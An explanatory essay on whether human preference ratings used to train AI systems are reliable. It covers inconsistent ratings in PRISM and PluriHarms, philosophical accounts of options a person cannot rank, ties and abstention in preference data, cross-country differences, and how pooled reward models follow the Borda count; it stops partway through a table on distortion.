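Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked with AI models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. They found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%.

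When Ghafouri and colleagues required both the user's message and the model's reply to be identical, only 65 of these 136 cases remained. In almost all the others the replies differed, so the person may have had good reason to rate them differently. An appendix reports a much higher rate, 55% of 43,933 similar pairs. A pool that large probably includes many pairs of different replies to one message, since PRISM showed people up to four replies to their first message.

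Ghafouri and colleagues classified by hand the 44 cases that remained when the model also had to be the same. They called 25 (57%) non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case of a constructed preference, a person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The answer might seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. In one of the artifacts, a person gave ratings of 47 and 1 to a "reply" that only repeated the user's message.

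The 57% is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases selected because the ratings differed, not among all annotators' answers. It leaves out people who rated an identical exchange consistently. The classification also depended heavily on the subject of the exchange, since the researchers considered, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other small talk were classified as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 involving opinions, values or tasks were. The 57% therefore partly reflects how many of the inconsistent ratings were of small talk.

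The most striking non-attitude came from a person who wrote "Hello" and rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. It seems unlikely that a preference explains all three ratings, but the rating form might explain some of them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that people rated replies with a slider that did not display the number. Scores cluster at the two ends of the scale and at 50, where people had not moved the slider. The 50 for the greeting may therefore mean that the person never rated that reply.

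After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM also showed two replies from the same model side by side. For a simple message, those replies could be identical. Someone who rated one of them 100 and left the other's slider at its starting value of 50 would then appear to have changed their mind by 50 points. Ghafouri and colleagues published three other examples that include a score of exactly 50, and in two of them the other score is 100. If these scores of 50 came from untouched sliders, they are measurement artifacts, and requiring people to move the slider would prevent them.

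### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (the greatest potential harm). Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar requests instead. These gave them 673 pairs of ratings, of which 240 (36%) differed by at least 15 points.

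But Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate one request as more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In one pair, for example, one request asked how a school records and shares grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator had rated the expected request as more harmful by more than 15 points. These annotators had noticed the difference between the requests, as a careful annotator should. Excluding these cases lowers the figure from 36% to about 20%.

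For the three pairs considered equivalent, ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as a constructed preference that depended on the wording.

One researcher alone decided that the requests in each pair were equivalent, and it is debatable whether this is true of all three pairs. In the second pair, one request asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps and doesn't include that limit. Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues count a stated safe purpose as a reason to rate a request as less harmful, so by that rule these two requests are not equivalent. In the reactor pair, the average ratings were 80 and 65. People may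 have reacted to the wording in the same way, or they may have agreed that one request is worse. The third pair asks for public facts about bank executives. Only 5% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but most people rated both requests close to 0, so there was little room for wording to affect the ratings.

The study also has no baseline, because nobody rated an identical request twice. Some people would probably have changed their rating by 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same. A follow-up survey tested two pairs of reworded requests on 15 people, and two of them changed a rating by at least 15 points. A sample of 15 is too small to estimate how common such changes are.

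### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. Inconsistency has a different meaning here. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by how widely the same person's ratings varied across random sets of requests:

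inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance in random sets of the same size

They treated a ratio well below 1 as a sign of structured preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. They split the annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew five people from each half and from the whole group. A request counted as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50.

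The published figure of 18.6% does not match the detailed results. Removing the more inconsistent half of annotators reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Using only that half reversed it on 11 requests. The published figure appears to add these two results, which total 28 requests, or just under 19%.

The ratio is also a poor measure of inconsistency for this dataset. Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from benign to clearly harmful, and people's average ratings rose with the intended level of harm. Suppose Ruth rates five requests about self-harm 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, because the first comes from someone trying to prevent it and the last asks for instructions. If her ratings vary as widely across other requests, her ratio is about 1, as if she had answered at random. Karim rates all five 100 and gets a ratio of 0, so he looks perfectly consistent because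 he ignored differences that Ruth noticed. The ratio doesn't measure whether either of them would give the same ratings again.

This may also help explain why the half of the annotators with lower ratios rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and why the ratio and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, but anyone who rates most requests in a theme near the top of the scale has little room to vary within it. Dividing by the person's overall variance removes only part of this effect, because their ratings may still differ widely between dangerous and harmless themes. Removing people with high ratios could therefore remove the more lenient annotators, which would change verdicts even if everyone's ratings were perfectly repeatable.

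The ratio also depends more on the theme than on the person. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, themes account for about half of the variance that annotators' traits don't explain, and lasting differences between annotators account for about a ninth. They found almost no link between the ratio and annotators' age, education, politics or other traits, so developers could not use these traits to screen annotators in advance.

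### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues address whether inattention could explain their results by noting that the PluriHarms data exclude people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining annotators distinguished clearly harmful requests from harmless ones. This makes it unlikely that many annotators ignored the task altogether, but they could still have had occasional lapses, since the session included 150 ratings and typically took about an hour. The rating of 0 for the reactor request could be a single mistake by an otherwise careful annotator.

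Another objection is that developers could extend their models of noise to cover these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this and suggest that social science can help identify which patterns to model, but developers would still need to know the pattern. When labels are flipped according to a reply's length, corrections work well when the method includes length as a possible cause. To correct for wording, developers would similarly need to know which words affect people and how.

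Developers might also hope that errors cancel out when they average many answers. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the errors they describe are systematic, for example because the same wording pushes many annotators in the same direction. That is a good reply for constructed preferences, but non-attitudes may be random. If a share n of annotators guess and the rest choose A at a rate p, then

observed rate = (1 − n)p + n/2

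If 40% of raters guess between two replies and 75% of the others choose reply A, A gets 65% of the votes. A would get the same share if 75% of all raters chose it and 20% of the labels were then flipped at random. A still wins, so a developer who only needs to know which reply is more popular can compensate by collecting more data. Guessing does more damage when the developer wants to learn each person's tastes, because a personalised model may treat a guesser's random choices as a preference.

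RLHF has also produced useful models, but that may not mean its data are good enough. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the errors may do little harm in ordinary use, or that models may learn sound patterns despite them. The human ratings used to test the models may also contain the same errors as those used to train them. Nobody has established which explanation is right.

Most projects could afford to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. It is less clear how developers should use the results, because they did not test whether filtering or reweighting answers produces a better reward model. Since filtering also leaves less data to learn from, a fair test would compare models trained on filtered data with models trained on an equally large random sample. It would also need to check whose answers the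 filter removed, because an apparent gain in safety might come only from dropping the more lenient annotators.

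## Options a person cannot rank

People can also answer inconsistently because their values, though settled, do not rank the two options. Suppose a user asks an AI system whether a business plan will work. Reply A bluntly lists all five of the plan's flaws, while Reply B kindly explains only the two worst. Ruth, who is comparing the replies, has cared about accuracy and kindness for years and reads both carefully, but her values do not determine how much kindness makes up for leaving out three flaws. If she has to choose, she may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday, and a system learning from her choices will treat the difference as noise.

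### Equal, incomparable, on a par or vague

Philosophers usually ask which of two options is better, but their distinctions also apply to what a person prefers. If Ruth is indifferent, the two replies are equally good to her. Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that options can instead be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that some of these options are still comparable, through a fourth relation she calls parity. John Broome argued in 1997 that such cases are vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that one option is better than the other.

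Andersson and Herlitz (2022) point out in *Value Incommensurability* that comparisons also need a standard. A is clearly better on accuracy, and B is clearly better on kindness. Ruth has difficulty only when she has to mark on the form which reply is better overall.

### The small-improvement argument

Raz proposed a test for telling incomparable options from equal ones. Let A+ be reply A with one confusing sentence rewritten.

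1. Ruth prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If A and B were equally good to her, she would prefer anything better than A to B as well.

A and B are therefore not equally good to her. The fourth premise follows from what "equally good" means. If two people weigh the same, anyone heavier than one is also heavier than the other. In terms of utility, if u(A) = u(B) and u(A+) > u(A), then u(A+) > u(B), which contradicts the third premise. So a single number for each reply cannot represent Ruth's preferences.

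Scoring each reply with two numbers can represent a pair that a person cannot rank. Suppose reply A is 4 points ahead of reply B in accuracy and 4 points behind in kindness. Ruth prefers one reply to another only if it is ahead in some respect and behind in none, so she cannot rank A against B. Rewriting a sentence in A produces A+, which is 5 points ahead of B in accuracy but still 4 points behind in kindness, so she cannot rank A+ against B either.

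### Objections to the premises

Ruth may simply be uncertain. If she would prefer A after thinking longer, the first premise is false, and her hesitation shows only that she has not worked out what she prefers. Andersson and Herlitz answer that some comparisons stay hard however much we learn. For example, asking experts will not determine whether music is a higher art than sculpture.

That answer works only when the person already has the relevant facts. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 people explained how they would choose between kidney patients. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision. Ruth might also choose A at once if she learned that the user was about to invest their savings. A developer can test for this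 kind of uncertainty by supplying the missing facts.

A and B may also be equal, with Ruth overlooking the improvement. The rewritten sentence is easy to notice when she compares A+ with A, because everything else is the same, but it is one of dozens of differences between A+ and B. Testing larger improvements helps separate the two explanations, since someone who was indifferent should soon prefer the improved reply, while someone who could not compare the two may need a larger improvement first. This difference is a matter of degree, so no single comparison is decisive.

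Broome objects that the first premise is too strong. If "better" is vague, then "A is better than B" may be not definitely true without being false. The same happens with other comparisons. *Incommensurateness is vagueness* gives the example of two colours that do not seem equally red, although neither seems redder than the other.

Broome's earlier case for this view depends on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Gradually improving A might produce a range of versions for which it is plainly false that either reply is better. That range would presumably have a blurred upper edge, where it is still false that B is better but no longer false that A is. But the principle implies that A is better in those cases, which would make the edge sharp. Broome concludes that no such range exists,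 so every hard case is a vague one.

*Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) calls the principle dubious. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) gives a formal model in which vagueness and incomparability can coexist. Chang argues that hard choices are not borderline cases. People can settle whether a man counts as bald by agreeing on a definition, but someone torn between two careers would still be torn after defining "better".

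Chang's own case for parity has a similar weakness. Suppose a reply is as blunt as A but wrong on every point, so that B is clearly better, and its errors are then corrected one at a time until it becomes A. If no small correction can turn comparable replies into incomparable ones, then A and B are comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equal, there must be a fourth relation. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is itself vague. The argument then resembles the heap puzzle, in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, yet the heap eventually disappears.

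A learner can leave much of this dispute unresolved, because incomparability, parity and vagueness all imply that the comparison will stay hard after one option is slightly improved. If the person were indifferent, they would then prefer the improved option.

| Account | A against B | A+ against B | What would produce a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Equal | A+ is better | Any slight improvement |
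| Incomparability | No ranking | Still no ranking | A large enough improvement |
| Parity | On a par | Still on a par | A large enough improvement |
| Vagueness | No definite ranking | Usually still none | A large improvement or a sharper definition of "better" |
| Uncertainty | A ranking Ruth does not know | Perhaps still unknown | More information |

### Why forced choices look alike

Ruth's choices may not match the preferences in the table if she has to pick a reply every time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suggest one way people might choose between incomparable options. The person combines their values using a weight that varies around its usual level from one choice to the next. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person who does this looks error-prone to a learner,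 and that the apparent error is largest when each option is better on a different value.

This is mathematically the same as the model of fluctuating tastes. With the weights and error size from the earlier example, Ruth picks A over B half the time, whether her weight varies or she is indifferent and makes random errors. She picks A+ over B 64% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second, so the improvement shifts her choices by almost the same amount. She would still choose A+ half the time only if she settled hard cases by a method unrelated to the replies, such as tossing a coin.

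Asking Ruth to choose between A+ and A gives a little more information, because random errors would sometimes lead her to pick A, while varying weights never would. But a person whose tastes change from day to day would also always pick A+. To distinguish that person from someone who has no ranking, a developer needs to offer "I cannot decide" as an answer. Someone with no ranking can choose it every time, while someone with changing tastes would rarely need it, because they have a definite preference each time.

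### Coin flips in kidney choices

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of letting people decline to choose. They showed 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups of about 60 people. One group had to choose a patient from each pair, while the other could also answer "flip a coin", and did so 30% of the time.

| Group and method of counting | Votes for the more popular patient |
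|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% |
| Could flip a coin, leaving out the flips | 89% |
| Could flip a coin, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient | 77% |

Neither way of handling the coin flips reproduces the votes of people who had to choose. If the groups with and without the coin option were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to decide. They were leaning towards one patient, though less strongly than people who chose willingly. For one pair, 35 of 62 people flipped a coin, yet 54 of the 60 people without that option chose the same patient.

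Choosing to flip a coin therefore doesn't reliably show that a person finds two options incomparable. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Most people would rather flip a coin, but when they have to choose, they overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker. Nothing favours the heavier drinker, so this is not a conflict between values, and people who were indifferent would not choose so consistently. They probably have a slight preference, which determines their answer when they are forced to choose, but think it too slight to decide who gets a kidney.

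In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people 40 random pairs each, with the coin available, and tested several models of when a person flips it. Each model gives a score to choosing each patient and to flipping the coin, and the answer with the highest score is the most likely. They fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. The table covers the 106 people who flipped at least once.

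| The person is indecisive when | People for whom this model fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients' utilities are close | 29 |
| Both patients have high utility | 22 |
| The patients' utilities are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low utility | 8 |
| Neither patient is ahead in every respect | 0 |

A neural network fitted best for 30 of the others, but it does not explain their indecision. A standard logit model fitted best for five people and random answering for one. McElfresh and colleagues link the first model in the table to Chang's parity, but that model describes near-equality, which the small-improvement argument is meant to rule out.

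The last model comes closest to representing incomparability, so its failure is some evidence that conflict between values was not the main cause of the coin flips. However, the model is crude because it scores each patient only by the respect in which they compare worst with the other. A patient who is slightly older and has two more dependants gets no credit for the dependants. This makes the model a poor predictor of which patient people choose when they do not flip a coin. People were already known to answer less consistently on harder kidney choices, and these results suggest that the reasons for this differ from person to person.

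Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models of the 2024–25 generation the option to flip a coin between patients, and the models used it much less often than people did. The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 answers from McElfresh and colleagues' larger study. The trained models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people differ in when they choose to flip, and the models were given only the patients' details, not who was answering.

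### Ties in preference data for AI

Human preference datasets seldom let annotators say they prefer neither reply, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), because that answer seems to carry no useful information about the replies. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two unnamed models, is an exception. Its ranking method counts a tie as both a win and a loss, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) explains. This assumes that a tie means the replies are equally good.

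In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption on about 160,000 comparisons from the site, of which 30% to 40% were ties. They used four rating systems to predict each result from earlier ones. When they stopped adjusting the models' ratings after a tie, predictions improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the system, even though ties were still among the results being predicted. Ties were hardly more common between models with similar ratings, but they were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

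Those ties probably mean that both replies were adequate. The most subjective questions produced fewer ties, when they should have produced more if users were mainly reporting conflicts between values. Tang and colleagues relied on a language model to rate the questions, and a user who cannot rank two replies may pick one anyway, so the result does not show that such conflicts are rare. AI judges provide even less evidence of these conflicts. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, and that figure includes cases where both replies were poor.

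Some developers now build ties into the reward model. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on generating video, reports that the standard Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs noticeably different scores, while a version that includes ties as a third outcome keeps their scores close. Close scores are right if the annotators were indifferent between the videos. If the annotators could not compare them, close scores would lead the model to predict, wrongly, that a slight improvement to either video would make it the favourite.

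To avoid this, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Their model gives each option a separate utility for each objective. With two objectives, let a be A's lead over B in accuracy and k its lead in kindness, which is negative if B is kinder. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

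- A is better: (a + k) / 2
- B is better: −(a + k) / 2
- equal: a constant, here 1
- incomparable: a multiple of the gap between a and k, here 0.5 × |a − k| / √2

| Pair | A is better | B is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference on either quality | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| A is 4 points more accurate, B is 4 points kinder | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| A is 5 points more accurate, B is 4 points kinder | 6% | 2% | 9% | 83% |
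| A is 4 points better on both | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that added the two utilities would predict a 50% chance of choosing either option in both of the first two pairs. Here the two pairs produce different answers, and the conflict remains after A improves by a point, as the small-improvement argument requires.

Letting people abstain may also make their remaining answers more reliable. Drago and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, who found that people chose more consistently when they could defer a choice.

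The extra detail makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues proved that no model with the properties they want has a loss that is convex in the utility differences, so training can settle on a solution that isn't the best. With two objectives, a learner can recover both from the answers, but not which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers, although the total utility of each option is still recoverable. The model also assumes that annotators call options incomparable only because their objectives conflict, but the people who flipped a coin over one extra drink a week had no such conflict.

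## Differences between people and between societies

Ruth could not rank the blunt reply against the kind one because her values conflicted. Two other annotators might each find the choice easy but pick opposite replies. If each person answers only once, a developer sees a split vote whether annotators are torn or disagree with one another, and a standard reward model treats the split as noise around a single preference. The resulting harm depends on how much people really differ and how strongly those who are outvoted feel.

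### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Developers often publish one combined label for each pair of replies, which hides disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual answers behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both replies in about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers counted the reply an annotator scored higher as the one that annotator preferred. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

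These rates do not by themselves show that people want different things. If four annotators all leaned towards the same reply in each pair, but each chose the other reply 14% of the time, they would fail to agree unanimously on 45% of pairs. People went against their own usual choice at that 14% rate when choosing between one controversial pair of kidney patients. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Wavering therefore probably explains part of the disagreement in preference data too.

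Noise is a less likely explanation for disagreement when both sides feel strongly, because a small retest of ChatGPT replies suggested that people repeat strong preferences more reliably than slight ones. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other.

To find out why annotators diverged, three of the researchers examined 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and marked every cause that seemed to apply. The table shows the main causes.

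| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals, worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| One reply refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

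Some of these disagreements are clearly matters of taste. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one reply was 356 words long and the other 53, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either. But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with one another about those causes. Because a difference in length is so easy to spot, they may also have blamed it for disagreements that had other causes. The table is better evidence that most disagreements have a plausible explanation than that each explanation is correct.

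### Differences between countries

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions through a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. It is the largest collection of moral choices from around the world. Visitors most strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But they spared the younger group only about three quarters of the time, partly because the dilemmas also varied in other ways, such as who was crossing illegally.

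Awad and colleagues then compared the averages of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, where the preference for sparing the young was much weaker.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, where people favoured the young, women and the physically fit more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

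Clustering will divide almost any data into groups, but these groups resemble an existing map of the world's cultures, which suggests they are not arbitrary. However, the visitors chose to take part and were probably more interested in technology than other people in their countries. Comparing national averages also cannot show how much people within each country differ.

In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed representative national samples totalling about 80,000 people in 76 countries. They measured patience, risk taking, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favours and to punish unfairness. Differences between national averages accounted for between 7.0% of the variation (for punishing unfairness) and 13.5% (for patience). The remaining 86.5% to 93% was among people in the same country.

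The share of variation within countries is somewhat inflated, because it includes answers that people would have changed on another day. For risk taking, 9.0% of the variation lay between countries. Bagaïni and colleagues found a reliability of roughly 60% for questions about risk. If only 60% of the total variation reflected lasting differences, 15% of that lasting variation would lie between countries and 85% within them.

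National averages can nevertheless differ clearly. For each of the six measures, at least 78% of country pairs differed by more than chance would explain. The widest regional gap in patience was 0.94 standard deviations, between South America and the more patient region of the United States, Canada and Australia. If patience follows a bell curve in both regions, a random person from the more patient region would be more patient than a random South American about three times in four. A developer who guessed which of two such users was more patient from their regions alone would therefore be wrong about one time in four, and the guess would be less accurate for most pairs of countries.

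### Preferences about AI replies around the world

PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings, was designed to study directly how people choose between chatbot replies, which is quite different from studying patience or crash dilemmas. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples from the United Kingdom and the United States matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. They ran 33 separate national studies elsewhere so that countries with many online workers would not dominate.

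Participants first described themselves and how they wanted an AI model to behave. They were then asked to hold six conversations each: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. The 21 models used were instructed to keep replies under about 50 words so that length would not determine the ratings. The study collected 8,011 conversations.

The models' ranking depended on who was judging. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so chance may explain some of these shifts. The evidence is stronger that no model suited most people. When American participants saw the most popular model beside three others, they rated it highest only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

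Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. When only men chose, other people tended to be worse off. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the population was slightly higher than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose, but people who were not white were worse off.

PRISM's conversations differ from person to person, which makes direct comparison hard. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a common set of 60 prompts with representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts. Most prompts had four replies, with one from each end of a scale of values, one balanced reply and one ordinary reply from a language model. There were two such scales, one running from traditional to secular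 values and the other from emphasising security to emphasising self-expression. In all five countries, the largest group of people was near the middle, but each combination of positions on the two scales also had a substantial share of people.

Some of that spread is probably due to chance. Each person's position on a scale came from about seven choices, which the researchers scored as 0, 0.5 or 1 and then averaged. Someone who picked at random among the three would score above 0.7 or below 0.3 about a quarter of the time.

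The same study compared people with 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models' replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. Such a narrow range can hide disagreement, because annotators can reveal a preference only if the options differ in the relevant way. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement, and only some annotators would like a reply that draws on religious faith. If all four candidate replies are secular, the annotators may appear to agree.

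When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They then tried to train models towards each set of values, with an AI judge choosing the preferred replies. Models trained on ordinary candidate replies beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on the more varied replies won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, in which at least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts.

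Adapting a model to other countries has had moderate success. In blind comparisons reported in *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a global dataset for training models on values, evaluators preferred the adapted model to the original 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result was not clearly different from chance. When the adapted model was compared with one trained on Community Alignment, evaluators preferred it 57% of the time overall, which was also not clearly different from chance.

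### Ten people and one reward model

Suppose ten people compare replies A and B. Seven slightly prefer A, with a difference in utility of 1, and three strongly prefer B, with a difference of 5. Choosing B gives the three a total gain of 15 and the other seven a total loss of 7, so B is better by an average of 0.8 per person.

If everybody always chooses what they prefer, A gets 70% of the choices. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, A's share depends on β, the reliability of their choices.

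| Reliability of choices | The seven choose A | The three choose A | A's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 62% | 8% | 46% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 1% | 51% |
| β = 2 | 88% | 0% | 62% |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 70% |

At β = 1, a reward model trained on everyone's choices would score A higher by 0.055, and the developer would train the system to produce A, even though it has the lower average utility. With noisier choices, at β = 0.5, the model would score B higher, because people with slight preferences waver and their choices partly cancel out, while people with strong preferences seldom waver. Inconsistency therefore carries some information about how much people care, which would be missing if people never made errors.

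More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake at β = 1. If a second group of ten all preferred A by 0.055, they would also choose A 51% of the time. With one answer from each anonymous person, the two groups would produce identical data, although B is better on average for the first group and A is better for the second. The developer needs other information, such as several answers from each person or the time people take to respond.

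Preferring B also requires the ethical judgement that a unit of utility means the same for all ten people and that the best reply has the highest average utility. Someone who thinks that each person should have one vote, however strongly they feel, would choose A. The developer should decide between these views deliberately, but using a standard reward model settles the question without anyone noticing.

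### Why pooled learning follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting score that here is the average share of comparisons a reply wins against the alternatives. With more than two replies, this ranking does not always follow the majority. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

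Ranking replies by the model's scores gives the same order as ranking them by wins, because the best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. A reply with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have won more comparisons overall.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that helps American students apply to college. The company that runs it asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.2 units, but four out of five customers would prefer that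 the assistant leave it out.

They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the customer's income or a momentary error of judgement. Pooling is harmless if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, independently of the others. The reward model then ranks replies by average utility, as people who treat disagreement as noise assume it will. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because rich and poor students differ far more about information on the grant than about most other advice.

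*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally large groups judge summaries and the winning summary is nobody's strong favourite.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

At β = 1, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, so it has the highest Borda count despite having the lowest average utility. If people made no errors, it would win 67%. A developer might conclude that people like medium-length summaries, even though two thirds of them would much rather have something else.

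The Borda count also depends on which replies the developer happens to include. In another of their examples, two equally large groups judge three replies. The average utilities are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second reply is best. The Borda count ranks it highest when the third reply makes up 2% of the sample, but at 4% it ranks the first reply highest. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the first reply does better against the third than the second does, and those comparisons now count for more.

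Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can reliably rank replies by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version of this for people who never make errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants reply A to win can mark its closest rival as worse than replies they like less.

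### How much average utility pooling can lose

These examples show that pooling can choose badly, but they don't show how badly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a system could achieve to the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same β.

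If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The case behind this limit resembles the example of the ten people, but with a smaller minority. Suppose β is 5 and about 9% of users value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining 91% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.04. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses the other reply only slightly more than half the time, so choices between any two replies split evenly. The data therefore provide no basis for picking A, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other reply.

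Without a limit on how far training can change the model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | Least distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
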